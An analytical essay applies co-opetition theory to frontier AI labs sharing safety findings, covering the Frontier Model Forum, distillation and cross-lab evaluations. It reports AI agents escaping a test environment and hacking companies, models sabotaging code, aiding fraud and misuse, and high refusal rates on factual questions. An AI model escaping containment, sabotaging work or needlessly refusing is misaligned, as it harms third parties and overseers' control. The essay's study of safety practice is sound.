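# Co-opetition among frontier AI labs: sharing safety work while competing on capabilities

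## What co-opetition is and how its authors analyse a business

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete for customers, researchers and scarce computing power. Some of them share findings from their safety work (research and testing to keep models from causing harm) with each other, but guard their work on capabilities (what the models can do). It is not obvious why a company would help its rivals, or where it should stop.

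Management scholars call it co-opetition when firms cooperate to create value while competing over how to divide it. Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton (2018) define it as "simultaneous competition and cooperation among firms with value creation intent". The theory comes mostly from Adam Brandenburger, who taught at Harvard Business School when the work began, and Barry Nalebuff of the Yale School of Management. Both are game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They published *The Right Game* (1995) in the Harvard Business Review, the book *Co-opetition* (1996), and *The Rules of Co-opetition* (2021), also in the Harvard Business Review. They took the word from Ray Noorda, who ran the networking-software company Novell and dealt with many firms that were both partners and rivals.

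Nalebuff and Brandenburger objected to the habit of talking about business as war. In a 1997 article, also called *Co-opetition*, they pointed out that a price war may have no winner. In *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, an essay for the magazine strategy+business, they described business as making and dividing a pie. A firm needs customers, suppliers, employees and others to make the pie. Once it is made, they all want a bigger slice, and that part is competition.

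### The value net

A value net is a map with the firm in the middle, customers above it, suppliers below, competitors on one side and complementors on the other. A complementor is a player whose product makes customers value the firm's product more, as software does for a computer. Armstrong (1997) recalled in his *Review of Co-opetition* that in almost three decades of asking students to list a firm's stakeholders, no one had ever mentioned complementors.

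To place another player on the map, ask what a customer would pay. Brandenburger and Nalebuff (2024), in *Symmetry and the Sixth Force*, give the test as an inequality, where WTP stands for willingness to pay:

WTP(A and B together) ≥ WTP(A alone) + WTP(B alone)

If that holds, A and B are complements. If the inequality is reversed, they are substitutes, and the firms selling them are competitors. A reader who would pay $10 a month for either of two newspapers, but only $14 for both, treats the papers as substitutes.

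Suppliers get a test of their own, which people tend to forget. Here the quantity is the least a supplier would accept for serving a firm. Two firms are complementors if the supplier would accept less for serving both than the sum of what it would want for serving each alone. They are competitors if it would want more, perhaps because it is short of capacity. *Co-opetition Framework*, a set of notes on the book, has the example of the computer makers Compaq and Dell. They fought over Intel's latest chips, yet each one's orders helped to pay for the research behind those chips, and so made the other better off. (Frontier labs also buy from a small number of chip makers.)

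A company can therefore have more than one role on the map. Samsung's phones compete with Apple's iPhone, but Samsung also supplies Apple with screens, an example Brandenburger highlighted in an excerpt published by NYU Stern (2019). Independent sellers are Amazon's complementors because they draw shoppers to its site, but once a shopper arrives, Amazon may prefer to make the sale itself. Brandenburger and Nalebuff call this "ex-ante complementarity and ex-post competition". In their book, they describe companies more generally as "complementors in making markets" and competitors in dividing them up, a line quoted in Athenarium's *Beyond war and competition*.

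### Added value and the card game

The map shows who is in the game but not how much each player can expect to get. For that, Brandenburger and Nalebuff use added value. A player's added value is the total value created with that player in the game, minus the total created without them. If everyone can bargain freely, no player should get more than their added value, because the others would do better to leave that player out. Brandenburger and Stuart proved in *Value-Based Business Strategy* that this limit holds under certain conditions. Their proof applies to a model of bargaining, and many people may in practice be paid more than their added value.

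Added value is easy to misapply when a product has several suppliers. Laptops need glass for their screens, so glass as a whole has enormous added value. But several companies make it, and laptop makers would hardly notice if any one of them disappeared. According to strategy+business, the added value of one company's glass tends to be pennies.

strategy+business' review of the book describes a card game that Brandenburger used to teach the concept. He keeps the 26 black cards from a pack and gives one red card to each of 26 students. The dean will pay $100 for every pair of one black card and one red, so there is $2,600 to win. The students must bargain individually.

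The natural result is an even split, with $50 for each student and $1,300 for Brandenburger, even though he looks like a monopolist. Without him there are no pairs, so his added value is the full $2,600. If any one student leaves, one black card has no partner and the total drops to $2,500, so her added value is $100. That is the full value of her deal with Brandenburger, so the two need each other's cards equally.

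If he destroys three of his black cards before the bargaining starts, only 23 pairs are possible and the total falls to $2,300. The total stays at $2,300 if a student then leaves, because 25 red cards remain for 23 black ones, so no single student adds anything to it. Three students will end up with nothing, and each would rather it were somebody else, so Brandenburger can play them off against one another. He comes out ahead if he gets more than about 57% of the value of each pair. At 80% he would take $1,840, and the students would share $460 instead of $1,300.

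This result depends heavily on the ban on collective bargaining. If the students could negotiate as one player, their joint added value would be the whole $2,300. An even split would then give Brandenburger $1,150, and burning the cards would have cost him $150.

Bonatti equates a "larger share of a smaller pie" with monopoly power in *Game Theory for Strategic Advantage*, a set of MIT lecture slides. Rivals who agree to restrict output want the same thing, which is why antitrust law treats them harshly. Other moves make the pie bigger. Two examples in *Biform Games* (Brandenburger and Stuart, 2004) show that the two kinds of move can look identical to the firm making them.

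In one example, a supplier can serve only one of two manufacturers, at a cost of $1. Buyers would pay $9 for the strong manufacturer's product and $3 for the weak one's. The supplier serves the strong firm, which creates $8 of value after costs. Because the weak firm would have bid up to $3 for the input, the supplier is sure of $2, and if it splits the other $6 evenly with the strong firm, it makes $5. If the supplier first spends $1 to put its own brand on the weak firm's product, buyers would pay $7 for that product. The supplier still serves the strong firm, so buyers get no better product and the total value after costs falls to $7. But the weak firm would now bid up to $7, so the supplier is sure of $5 after costs, and if it splits the other $2 evenly with the strong firm, it makes $6.

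The other example has two firms with two units each to sell, at no production cost, and three buyers who would pay $4 for the current product or $7 for a new one. Developing the new one costs a firm $5. If neither firm develops it, the total value is $12, and the buyers keep all of it because there are more units than buyers. If one firm develops it, the total value after costs is $13, and that firm makes $1. If both do, they pay twice for the same advance, so the total falls to $11. Because the firms compete, the buyers get all the gains, and each firm loses $5.

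The supplier with its brand and the lone innovator each gain $1, but the supplier's move reduces the total by $1 while the innovator's increases it by $1. So you can't tell from a firm's profit from changing the game whether anyone else is better off.

### Five things a firm can change

*The Right Game* presents strategy as "actively shaping the game you play, not just playing the game you find". The book groups the ways to do this under the acronym PARTS: players, added values, rules, tactics and scope.

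Changing the players means bringing someone else into a business or entering it yourself. Holland Sweetener challenged NutraSweet for the business of Coke and Pepsi. As Armstrong retells it, the challenge strengthened the two drinks companies' bargaining position with NutraSweet, which then kept the contract. Holland Sweetener should have asked Coke and Pepsi to pay for its bid, because the bid was valuable to them and it received nothing in return.

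A firm can raise its own added value or limit that of others. Robert Taylor, who brought liquid soap to the mass market, expected Procter & Gamble to copy him. According to strategy+business, he spent several times his net worth on 100 million dispenser pumps, and the resulting pump shortage kept larger companies from following him. While the shortage lasted, liquid soap was hard to get from anyone else.

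Rules include contracts, laws and customs. Bonatti gives the example of the right of first refusal, a clause that lets a sports club match any outside offer to one of its players. Preparing an offer costs a rival club money, and the current club will match any offer worth matching, so the rival doesn't bid. The current club can then keep the player for almost nothing.

Tactics are moves that change what other players believe. In one case from the 1995 article, Rupert Murdoch's New York Post convincingly showed a competing tabloid what a price war would cost without starting one.

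Scope concerns the links between one game and another. In the 1980s Epson, whose main business was dot-matrix printers, entered the laser market with a low price. Hewlett-Packard, Toshiba and others cut their prices in response. According to Athenarium, Epson's margins on laser printers suffered, and cheap laser printers then drew customers away from dot-matrix printers. Epson had treated the markets as separate games, although its customers were choosing between the two kinds of printer.

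Reviewers at the time asked whether these were more than good stories. Barbara Presley Noble, writing in strategy+business, found Taylor's gamble clever but couldn't see what made it game theory rather than good business sense. Armstrong liked the book but objected that it supports its advice with anecdotes. He had found no evidence that game theory helps managers predict what a rival will do. In his own experiments on eight real conflicts, people who acted out the roles predicted the outcome correctly 63.6% of the time, against 18.2% for people who only thought about the conflicts. Neither group was using game theory, so the comparison is indirect. Still, it is fair to treat PARTS as a way of finding options a manager would otherwise miss, and to want separate evidence before forecasting how a rival will respond.

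### Porter's objection

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School had a more basic complaint about complementors. His 1980 framework explains an industry's profits by five forces: the power of buyers, the power of suppliers, rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants and the threat of substitutes. As any of these grows, profits fall. In 2008 Porter argued that complements should not be counted as a sixth force, because strong complements can either raise or lower profits, and they do so only by affecting the other five. Microsoft's programming tools, for example, made it easier to write application software, which also made it easier for new competitors to enter that business.

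Brandenburger and Nalebuff reply that Porter conflates two effects. A complement always helps by raising what customers will pay, but it may also change the other forces, which can help or hurt. The delivery service DoorDash, for example, brings restaurants more orders but makes their location matter less, so they compete harder with one another. Substitutes can also help or hurt, yet they still count as a force. In a model Brandenburger and Nalebuff construct, two makers of branded drugs each charge a price of 1 and earn a combined profit of 1. Cheap generics then take 40% of the market. The remaining customers are loyal, so the branded price rises to 1.98 and combined profit rises to 1.188.

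They use Microsoft between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s to argue against the claim that complements affect profits only through the other five forces. Microsoft had weak customers, weak suppliers, no close rival, no likely entrant and no good substitute. On Porter's account, it should have captured nearly all the value in the personal computer. Yet Intel, which made the complementary processors, earned roughly as much profit on each PC as Microsoft did. If many firms had sold interchangeable processors, Microsoft could have doubled its profits without any change in the five forces.

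The Microsoft case seems the stronger half of the reply. It is almost true by definition that a complement's direct effect is positive, and managers care about the net effect, which Brandenburger and Nalebuff agree can be positive or negative. Intel's profits are harder to explain away. They also correct an overly favourable view of complementors, which help create value but then want a large share of it.

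### When to cooperate with a rival

By 2021 the authors were asking when a firm should work with a direct competitor. Their simplest reasons, quoted in Jayawardhana's *Co-opetition Dynamics*, are to save costs and avoid duplicated effort. The two firms that each spent $5 on the same new product had such a reason to cooperate. Some projects are also too big or too risky for one company.

In HBR IdeaCast's *When to Team Up with Your Competition* (2020), Nalebuff argues that cooperating with a rival may be better than not cooperating, even when the gain is doubtful. A firm has to compare cooperating with what would happen if it refused, which may be worse than its present position because a rejected rival can often find another partner. The most a firm can expect from a deal is its added value. If two firms could make $10 million together, and the rival could make $6 million without the other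 firm, that firm's added value is $4 million.

A firm should hold back its "secret sauce", the thing it does that its rivals can't. Brandenburger and Stuart had already given the reason, which is that a firm has added value only if it differs from its competitors in some way that matters. A firm that gives that difference away loses its added value, like a student with a red card when there are too few black ones.

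Firms can still share something valuable. BusinessBecause quotes a case in which each party has a valuable advantage of its own and sharing "puts everyone involved ahead of their common rivals". Both firms give up an advantage over each other and gain one over their other rivals. Customers also gain if the exchange produces something better, but not if it only weakens the firms left outside it. Nalebuff adds that many such deals never happen because managers who believe that others must fail for them to succeed find it hard to cooperate.

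## Working out what rival AI labs gain by sharing safety work

To apply this theory to AI labs, start with the value net of one of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its business in detail before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. (The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).)

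### Anthropic's value net

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses paid Anthropic about $13.1 billion in usage fees in the first half of 2026, roughly 80% of its revenue. Many of these customers can leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and owes much of the money even if it doesn't use the capacity.

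Several companies appear in more than one place on the map:

| Place in the value net | Who is there |
|---|---|
| Customers | Businesses and individual subscribers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX |
| Suppliers | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX for computing power; Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD for chips |
| Competitors | OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Complementors | Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud platforms sell Claude |

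Google appears in every row of the table. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) lists it as a shareholder in Anthropic, a supplier of chips and cloud capacity, a sales channel for Claude, and a competitor through its Gemini models. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and has capped Google's ownership at 14.99%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

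Google therefore earns something when a business chooses Claude over Gemini. Its stake also gives it a reason to help Anthropic avoid accidents, since it loses money if Anthropic's value falls. But Google also wants to sell Gemini. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns investors its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Anthropic would find it hard to leave these suppliers, because cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

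### When a rival is a complementor

Anthropic has an interest in OpenAI's safety, even though the two compete and most customers would treat OpenAI's models as substitutes for Claude. Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Two labs' safety records can therefore be complements even when their products are substitutes. If OpenAI has fewer accidents, customers have less reason to distrust AI in general, and governments have less reason to put new rules on Anthropic.

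OpenAI had such an incident in July 2026, when its AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counts this among the disclosures that built support for slowing down AI development, along with two alarming ones by Anthropic. The proposals for a slowdown would apply to every leading lab, including those that had nothing to do with the breach.

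An accident at one lab can also send its customers to another. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, so it might gain some of the customers a careless rival loses. A rival is a complementor in this sense only if its accidents harm the other labs, through lost trust and new rules, more than they help them by bringing in new business. That depends on whether customers and governments can tell careful labs from careless ones.

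### Five moves open to a lab

The PARTS list shows what else a lab can change about its game. Anthropic is changing the *players* by setting up its own data centres with outside partners, which will make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it.

It has also reduced the *added value* of its suppliers. Its software can move work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so each supplier is easier to replace.

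On *rules*, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes except where the law requires them. This lets Anthropic take a competitor's money without giving that competitor a say in how the company is run.

OpenAI provides an example of *tactics*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the industry needs to pace AI development and that OpenAI had helped word a staff petition asking for this. If rivals believe him, they have less reason to fear that OpenAI would race ahead while they slowed down.

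*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, which ties Google's investment to the market where the two compete. A lab that shares safety work instead tries to limit the scope of cooperation to safety, without weakening its position on capabilities.

### A sharing decision in numbers

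Suppose a lab has developed a defence that would cut a rival's yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 6%. An incident at the rival would cost the first lab $2 billion in lost trust and new regulation, after allowing for any customers it gained. (These figures are invented.) Giving the defence away is then worth 4% of $2 billion, or $80 million a year, to the first lab.

Against that, the lab has to set what it loses by making its rival stronger. If that cost is $50 million a year, the lab comes out $30 million ahead and should share. If it is $120 million, the lab would lose $40 million and should withhold. But if the rival offers something in return that is worth $60 million, the lab is $20 million ahead and should share after all. In general, a lab gains from sharing when

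A lab gains from sharing safety work with a rival when the benefits exceed what it gives up by helping that rival. The benefits are the value of what the lab gets back, plus the fall in the rival's risk of an incident multiplied by the loss an incident would cause the lab.

The fall in risk is the hardest of these to estimate, and the answer is sensitive to it. If the defence cut the rival's risk only from 10% to 8%, sharing would be worth $40 million, and the lab would withhold even at the lower cost. At the higher cost, if the lab got nothing in return, the risk would have to fall by more than six percentage points for sharing to be worthwhile.

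The calculation also counts only the lab's own gains and losses. Suppose the same incident would do $20 billion of harm to people outside the industry. The defence would then save them an average of $800 million a year, but the lab doesn't count that saving, so it still withholds the defence to avoid a net loss of $40 million. Labs will share too little whenever outsiders bear most of the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, similarly complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else.

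Making the rival pay for the harm it causes would help only indirectly. The rival would be willing to pay more for the defence, but the lab that has the defence would gain no more than before by giving it away.

### Two models of research between rivals

Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) examines whether two competitors do more research when they plan it together. In its model, two identical firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and a fraction β of each firm's saving, called the spillover, passes to its rival for free. The firms compete on output whether or not they cooperate on research.

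With straight-line demand, a firm's output rises with its rival's cost and falls with twice its own. So if the rival's research cuts the rival's cost by $1 and the firm's own cost by β dollars, the firm's output changes in proportion to

2β − 1.

When β is above one half, each firm gains from the other's research. Firms that plan separately ignore the gain to the other firm, so firms that plan together do more research. When β is below one half, research by one firm hurts the other, and firms that plan together do less of it. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin later published a correction because a reversed inequality in the article had obscured this second result.

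The threshold depends on the kind of competition. Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2008) found that it is above one half when firms compete by setting prices. Labs set prices, but a shortage of computing power limits how much they can sell, so neither version fits them exactly.

A bigger difference is that safety research at a rival can help a lab that learns nothing from it, because the rival becomes less likely to have an accident that hurts them both. In the model, a rival's research helps a firm only by lowering the firm's own costs. Adding the benefit of fewer accidents would bring the threshold for safety research below one half. Cooperating firms in the model also set their research budgets together but leave the spillover unchanged, whereas a lab that hands over a defence increases the spillover. The model is therefore better evidence for funding safety research jointly than for giving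 away results.

The second model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives a reason to be careful about what labs tell each other. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

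Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is about 0.3 or lower, because above that the other team could win by dropping its own precautions. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%, and it rises to 90% if the lead shrinks to 0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. These results assume that one winner takes everything and that safety always slows a team down. Labs that expect to sell to many customers for years are under less pressure than the model assumes. Still, the model gives a lab a reason not to tell rivals how close it is to its next big advance.

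Labs have most reason to share information that prevents accidents without helping anyone build a more capable model or revealing who is ahead. Good examples are security flaws in software that several labs use and descriptions of attacks that got past a model's safeguards. Tests for dangerous behaviour usually qualify, although a lab may want to keep its own models' scores private. Training methods and progress reports are poor candidates, even when a lab has a safety reason to discuss them.

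### Can safety be separated from capabilities?

All this assumes that labs can share safety work without sharing capability work. Many people doubt it, and some research clearly does both jobs.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The same skill can be used to repair flaws or to attack systems. If Anthropic explained to a rival how the model acquired it, the rival could secure its own systems better, but it could also build a stronger model. Rivals learn something about Anthropic's progress even from the announcement.

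The July breach at OpenAI is a better example of how safety knowledge can be separated from capabilities. To prevent a similar breach, another lab needs to know how the agents got out of the test environment and what would have stopped them. Knowing this would not make its models better at writing code or answering questions.

Sharing information about the incident could still put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Altman said that the incident forced the company to pause its model training, and a rival that learned from it might avoid a similar pause. So even information purely about safety can help a competitor. In the worked example, that help counts against sharing, but it may well be small enough that sharing is still worthwhile.

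The objection is much stronger for sharing methods than for sharing findings. Anthropic could give a rival a list of flaws to fix without explaining how to train a model that finds them.

### A prisoner's dilemma, or competition on safety?

Axios describes the labs' choice about whether to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition that OpenAI helped to word, and they said no lab could risk slowing down alone.

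Sharing safety work can have the same structure. Return to the case in which helping a rival costs $120 million, and suppose that two similar labs each have a defence to offer. Giving one away means a net loss of $40 million, and receiving one is worth $60 million. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Lab B shares | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A shares** | A gains 20, B gains 20 | A loses 40, B gains 60 |
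| **Lab A withholds** | A gains 60, B loses 40 | Neither gains |

Each lab does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and gain nothing. If helping the other lab costs only $50 million, there is no dilemma, because each lab gains $30 million by sharing even if it gets nothing back.

Repeating the exchange can also solve the problem. Suppose each lab would stop sharing for good if the other cheated. Cheating brings in $60 million once, while honest exchange brings in $20 million a year, so honest exchange earns more if both labs expect the arrangement to last more than three years. A lab that expects to win the race before then has less reason to share honestly.

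The more hopeful view is that labs can compete on safety. If businesses prefer a safer model, a lab that spends more on safety can earn some of the money back, and its rivals have to keep up. Anthropic markets itself to businesses partly on safety.

But Anthropic doesn't seem to think this is enough to let it slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators whatever other labs do, but to pace development only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. A lab can show customers that it hosts outside evaluators, and doing so costs far less than falling behind. So the prisoner's dilemma seems to describe slowing down better, while competition may work for safety measures that customers can see and care about. Customers have less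 reason to pay for measures that protect other people.

Competition on safety leads labs to do more safety research, but it also makes sharing harder. If customers choose Claude because they think it is safer, Anthropic's safety methods are part of its competitive advantage, and it may have a reason to keep its results to itself.

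## Exchanging warnings and testing each other's models

Frontier labs mostly warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In May 2026 the Forum still listed only those six members, so SpaceX and the Chinese labs were not members.

### What the Forum's members tell each other

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Threats are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. Capabilities of concern are skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as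 helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Labs have the least reason to be frank about capabilities of concern, because a lab that warns rivals its new model can break into well-defended networks also reveals how good the model is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared the information the agreement covers. But its examples are security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which wouldn't reveal much to a rival about who is ahead.

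Only members receive the information, through a confidential system that the Forum built to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. They may use it for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security. One is to create training data that fixes a known safety gap, so a warning from one lab can affect how another trains its model. The limits are probably hard to enforce, since researchers can't forget what they learned for safety work when they work on capabilities.

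The Frontier Model Forum claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but doesn't describe one. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents about the exchange, and none of them gives the number of warnings, who sent them or how quickly the other labs acted. The Forum has good reason to keep the details secret, because attackers could use a description of a working jailbreak, but a yearly count seems unlikely to help them. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or some only receive warnings. Members need to know this too, because a lab can't respond to a rival that has stopped contributing unless it notices.

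Telling a rival about a problem also differs from reporting it to the government. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as continuous, voluntary and mutual. An incident report goes one way, to an authority, after a specific event, and usually because the law requires it. Near misses belong in information sharing, while the July 2026 breach at OpenAI would presumably have belonged in an incident report.

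The Forum warns that labs will share less if telling each other about a problem can trigger a duty to report it. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a regulator might reasonably object to not being told about a danger that six companies know about.

### Sharing information about distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum for a more commercial purpose, sharing information to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a company can collect by sending the stronger model huge numbers of questions. The labs' terms of service forbid this. If OpenAI closes the accounts involved, the company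 can try again with Claude, so a description of the accounts is useful to Anthropic.

The labs have a clear commercial motive. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that many top Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones. A lab that pays for expensive research loses money if a competitor can copy the results and undercut it.

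Copying also raises a safety concern, because American labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a competitor can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. The danger depends on which skills are copied. Collecting a model's answers about tax law threatens the lab's revenue, but collecting its answers about finding security flaws may endanger the public.

The exchange probably protects both safety and revenue, but it protects revenue more reliably, since every copy it prevents would have competed with the labs' products and only some would have been dangerous. Customers who wanted a cheap alternative lose out. The three labs could also agree to the exchange easily, because it helps them all against the same competitors and none of them has to give up much of an advantage over the other two.

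### The 2025 cross-evaluation

A lab can only warn others about problems it has noticed. In a cross-evaluation, labs run their own safety tests on each other's models, hoping to find problems the developer missed. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to customers. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both labs relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

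The two companies' models differed most on hallucination, or presenting something false as fact. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and Claude declined to answer up to 70% of them. On questions about real people, o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often than Claude. On these questions, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more things up.

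On another set of short questions, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and both Claude models. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. One answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The other answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The second looks more knowledgeable if you count right answers and less truthful if you count wrong ones, but the only difference is how willing it is to guess. Claude's willingness to guess also varied by subject. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions, but Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions.

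Anthropic's tests found more serious problems with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were often willing to help with misuse, and even gave detailed instructions for making drugs. o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. Claude was more cautious about misuse, but Briefly's identically titled summary of the same report adds that Claude was regularly sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily, and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

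To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 questions that its models should refuse and disguised each in about 20 ways. o3 and o4-mini seemed to resist slightly better than Claude. But after reading the failures, OpenAI's researchers judged that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which tended to misclassify Claude's more nuanced refusals as compliance. VentureBeat concluded that both labs had found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, harder to jailbreak than ordinary chat models. On tests of whether models would deceive the people overseeing them, neither company's models did consistently better.

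These scores are now out of date, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published them and both labs have released several generations of models since. The lessons about the testing method are more lasting. OpenAI said it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, but it found Anthropic's more unusual tests useful, such as those on whistleblowing.

### Where testing by rivals falls short

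Each lab chose its own tests, and OpenAI had developed many of its own by looking for faults in its own models. For one set, people had found ways to get particular OpenAI models to disregard their instructions over several messages. OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude, which did well, but nobody had put the same effort into finding what would work on Claude.

The exercise did not include unreleased models, although a warning is most useful before release. A rival with a customer's access also can't see what happens inside a lab, so it could not have seen the July breach at OpenAI as it happened.

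Access can also end at any time. According to Briefly, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use that involved a different team at OpenAI. Anthropic said that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tools in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with them. OpenAI replied that companies in the industry routinely test each other's models, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for safety testing, but it could still withdraw that access later.

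A contract could have fixed that, and the two labs nearly signed one in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the story in September. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short summary from a Chinese financial news service, gives the terms. Under the legally binding deal, each lab would have had API access to the other's released models, though still not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

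The labs dropped the deal at the contract stage "for unknown reasons", according to a podcast quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan points to two likely obstacles. One is that a tester could use the answers it collects for distillation. This seems the weaker explanation, since anyone can buy access to a released model and the contract would have stopped the labs from keeping data.

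The other obstacle is legal liability. If a rival warns a lab about a model and the lab releases it anyway, there is a written record that the lab knew of the risk. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". The record would make a warning harder to ignore, which is good for the public, but it would also give a lab's lawyers a reason to advise against inviting one. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will almost certainly have to be compulsory.

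A lab can test a rival's released models without any agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud. The team includes an Anthropic researcher, and the work follows a 2025 study of models from across the industry. But without an agreement, the tester has to work around the safeguards that every customer gets, and the model's developer hasn't agreed to act on the results.

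### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator who works inside a lab can see much more than a rival can. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

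OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outside review has already produced a public disagreement at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgement drew on non-public data about Anthropic's own research, so a rival testing a released model through an API would have had little chance of making it.

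Readers have to take much of METR's assessment of Anthropic on trust, though. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But it can redact the evidence, and it removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

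SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a check at all. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this criticism, but Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority still gives METR a reason to be careful about criticizing it.

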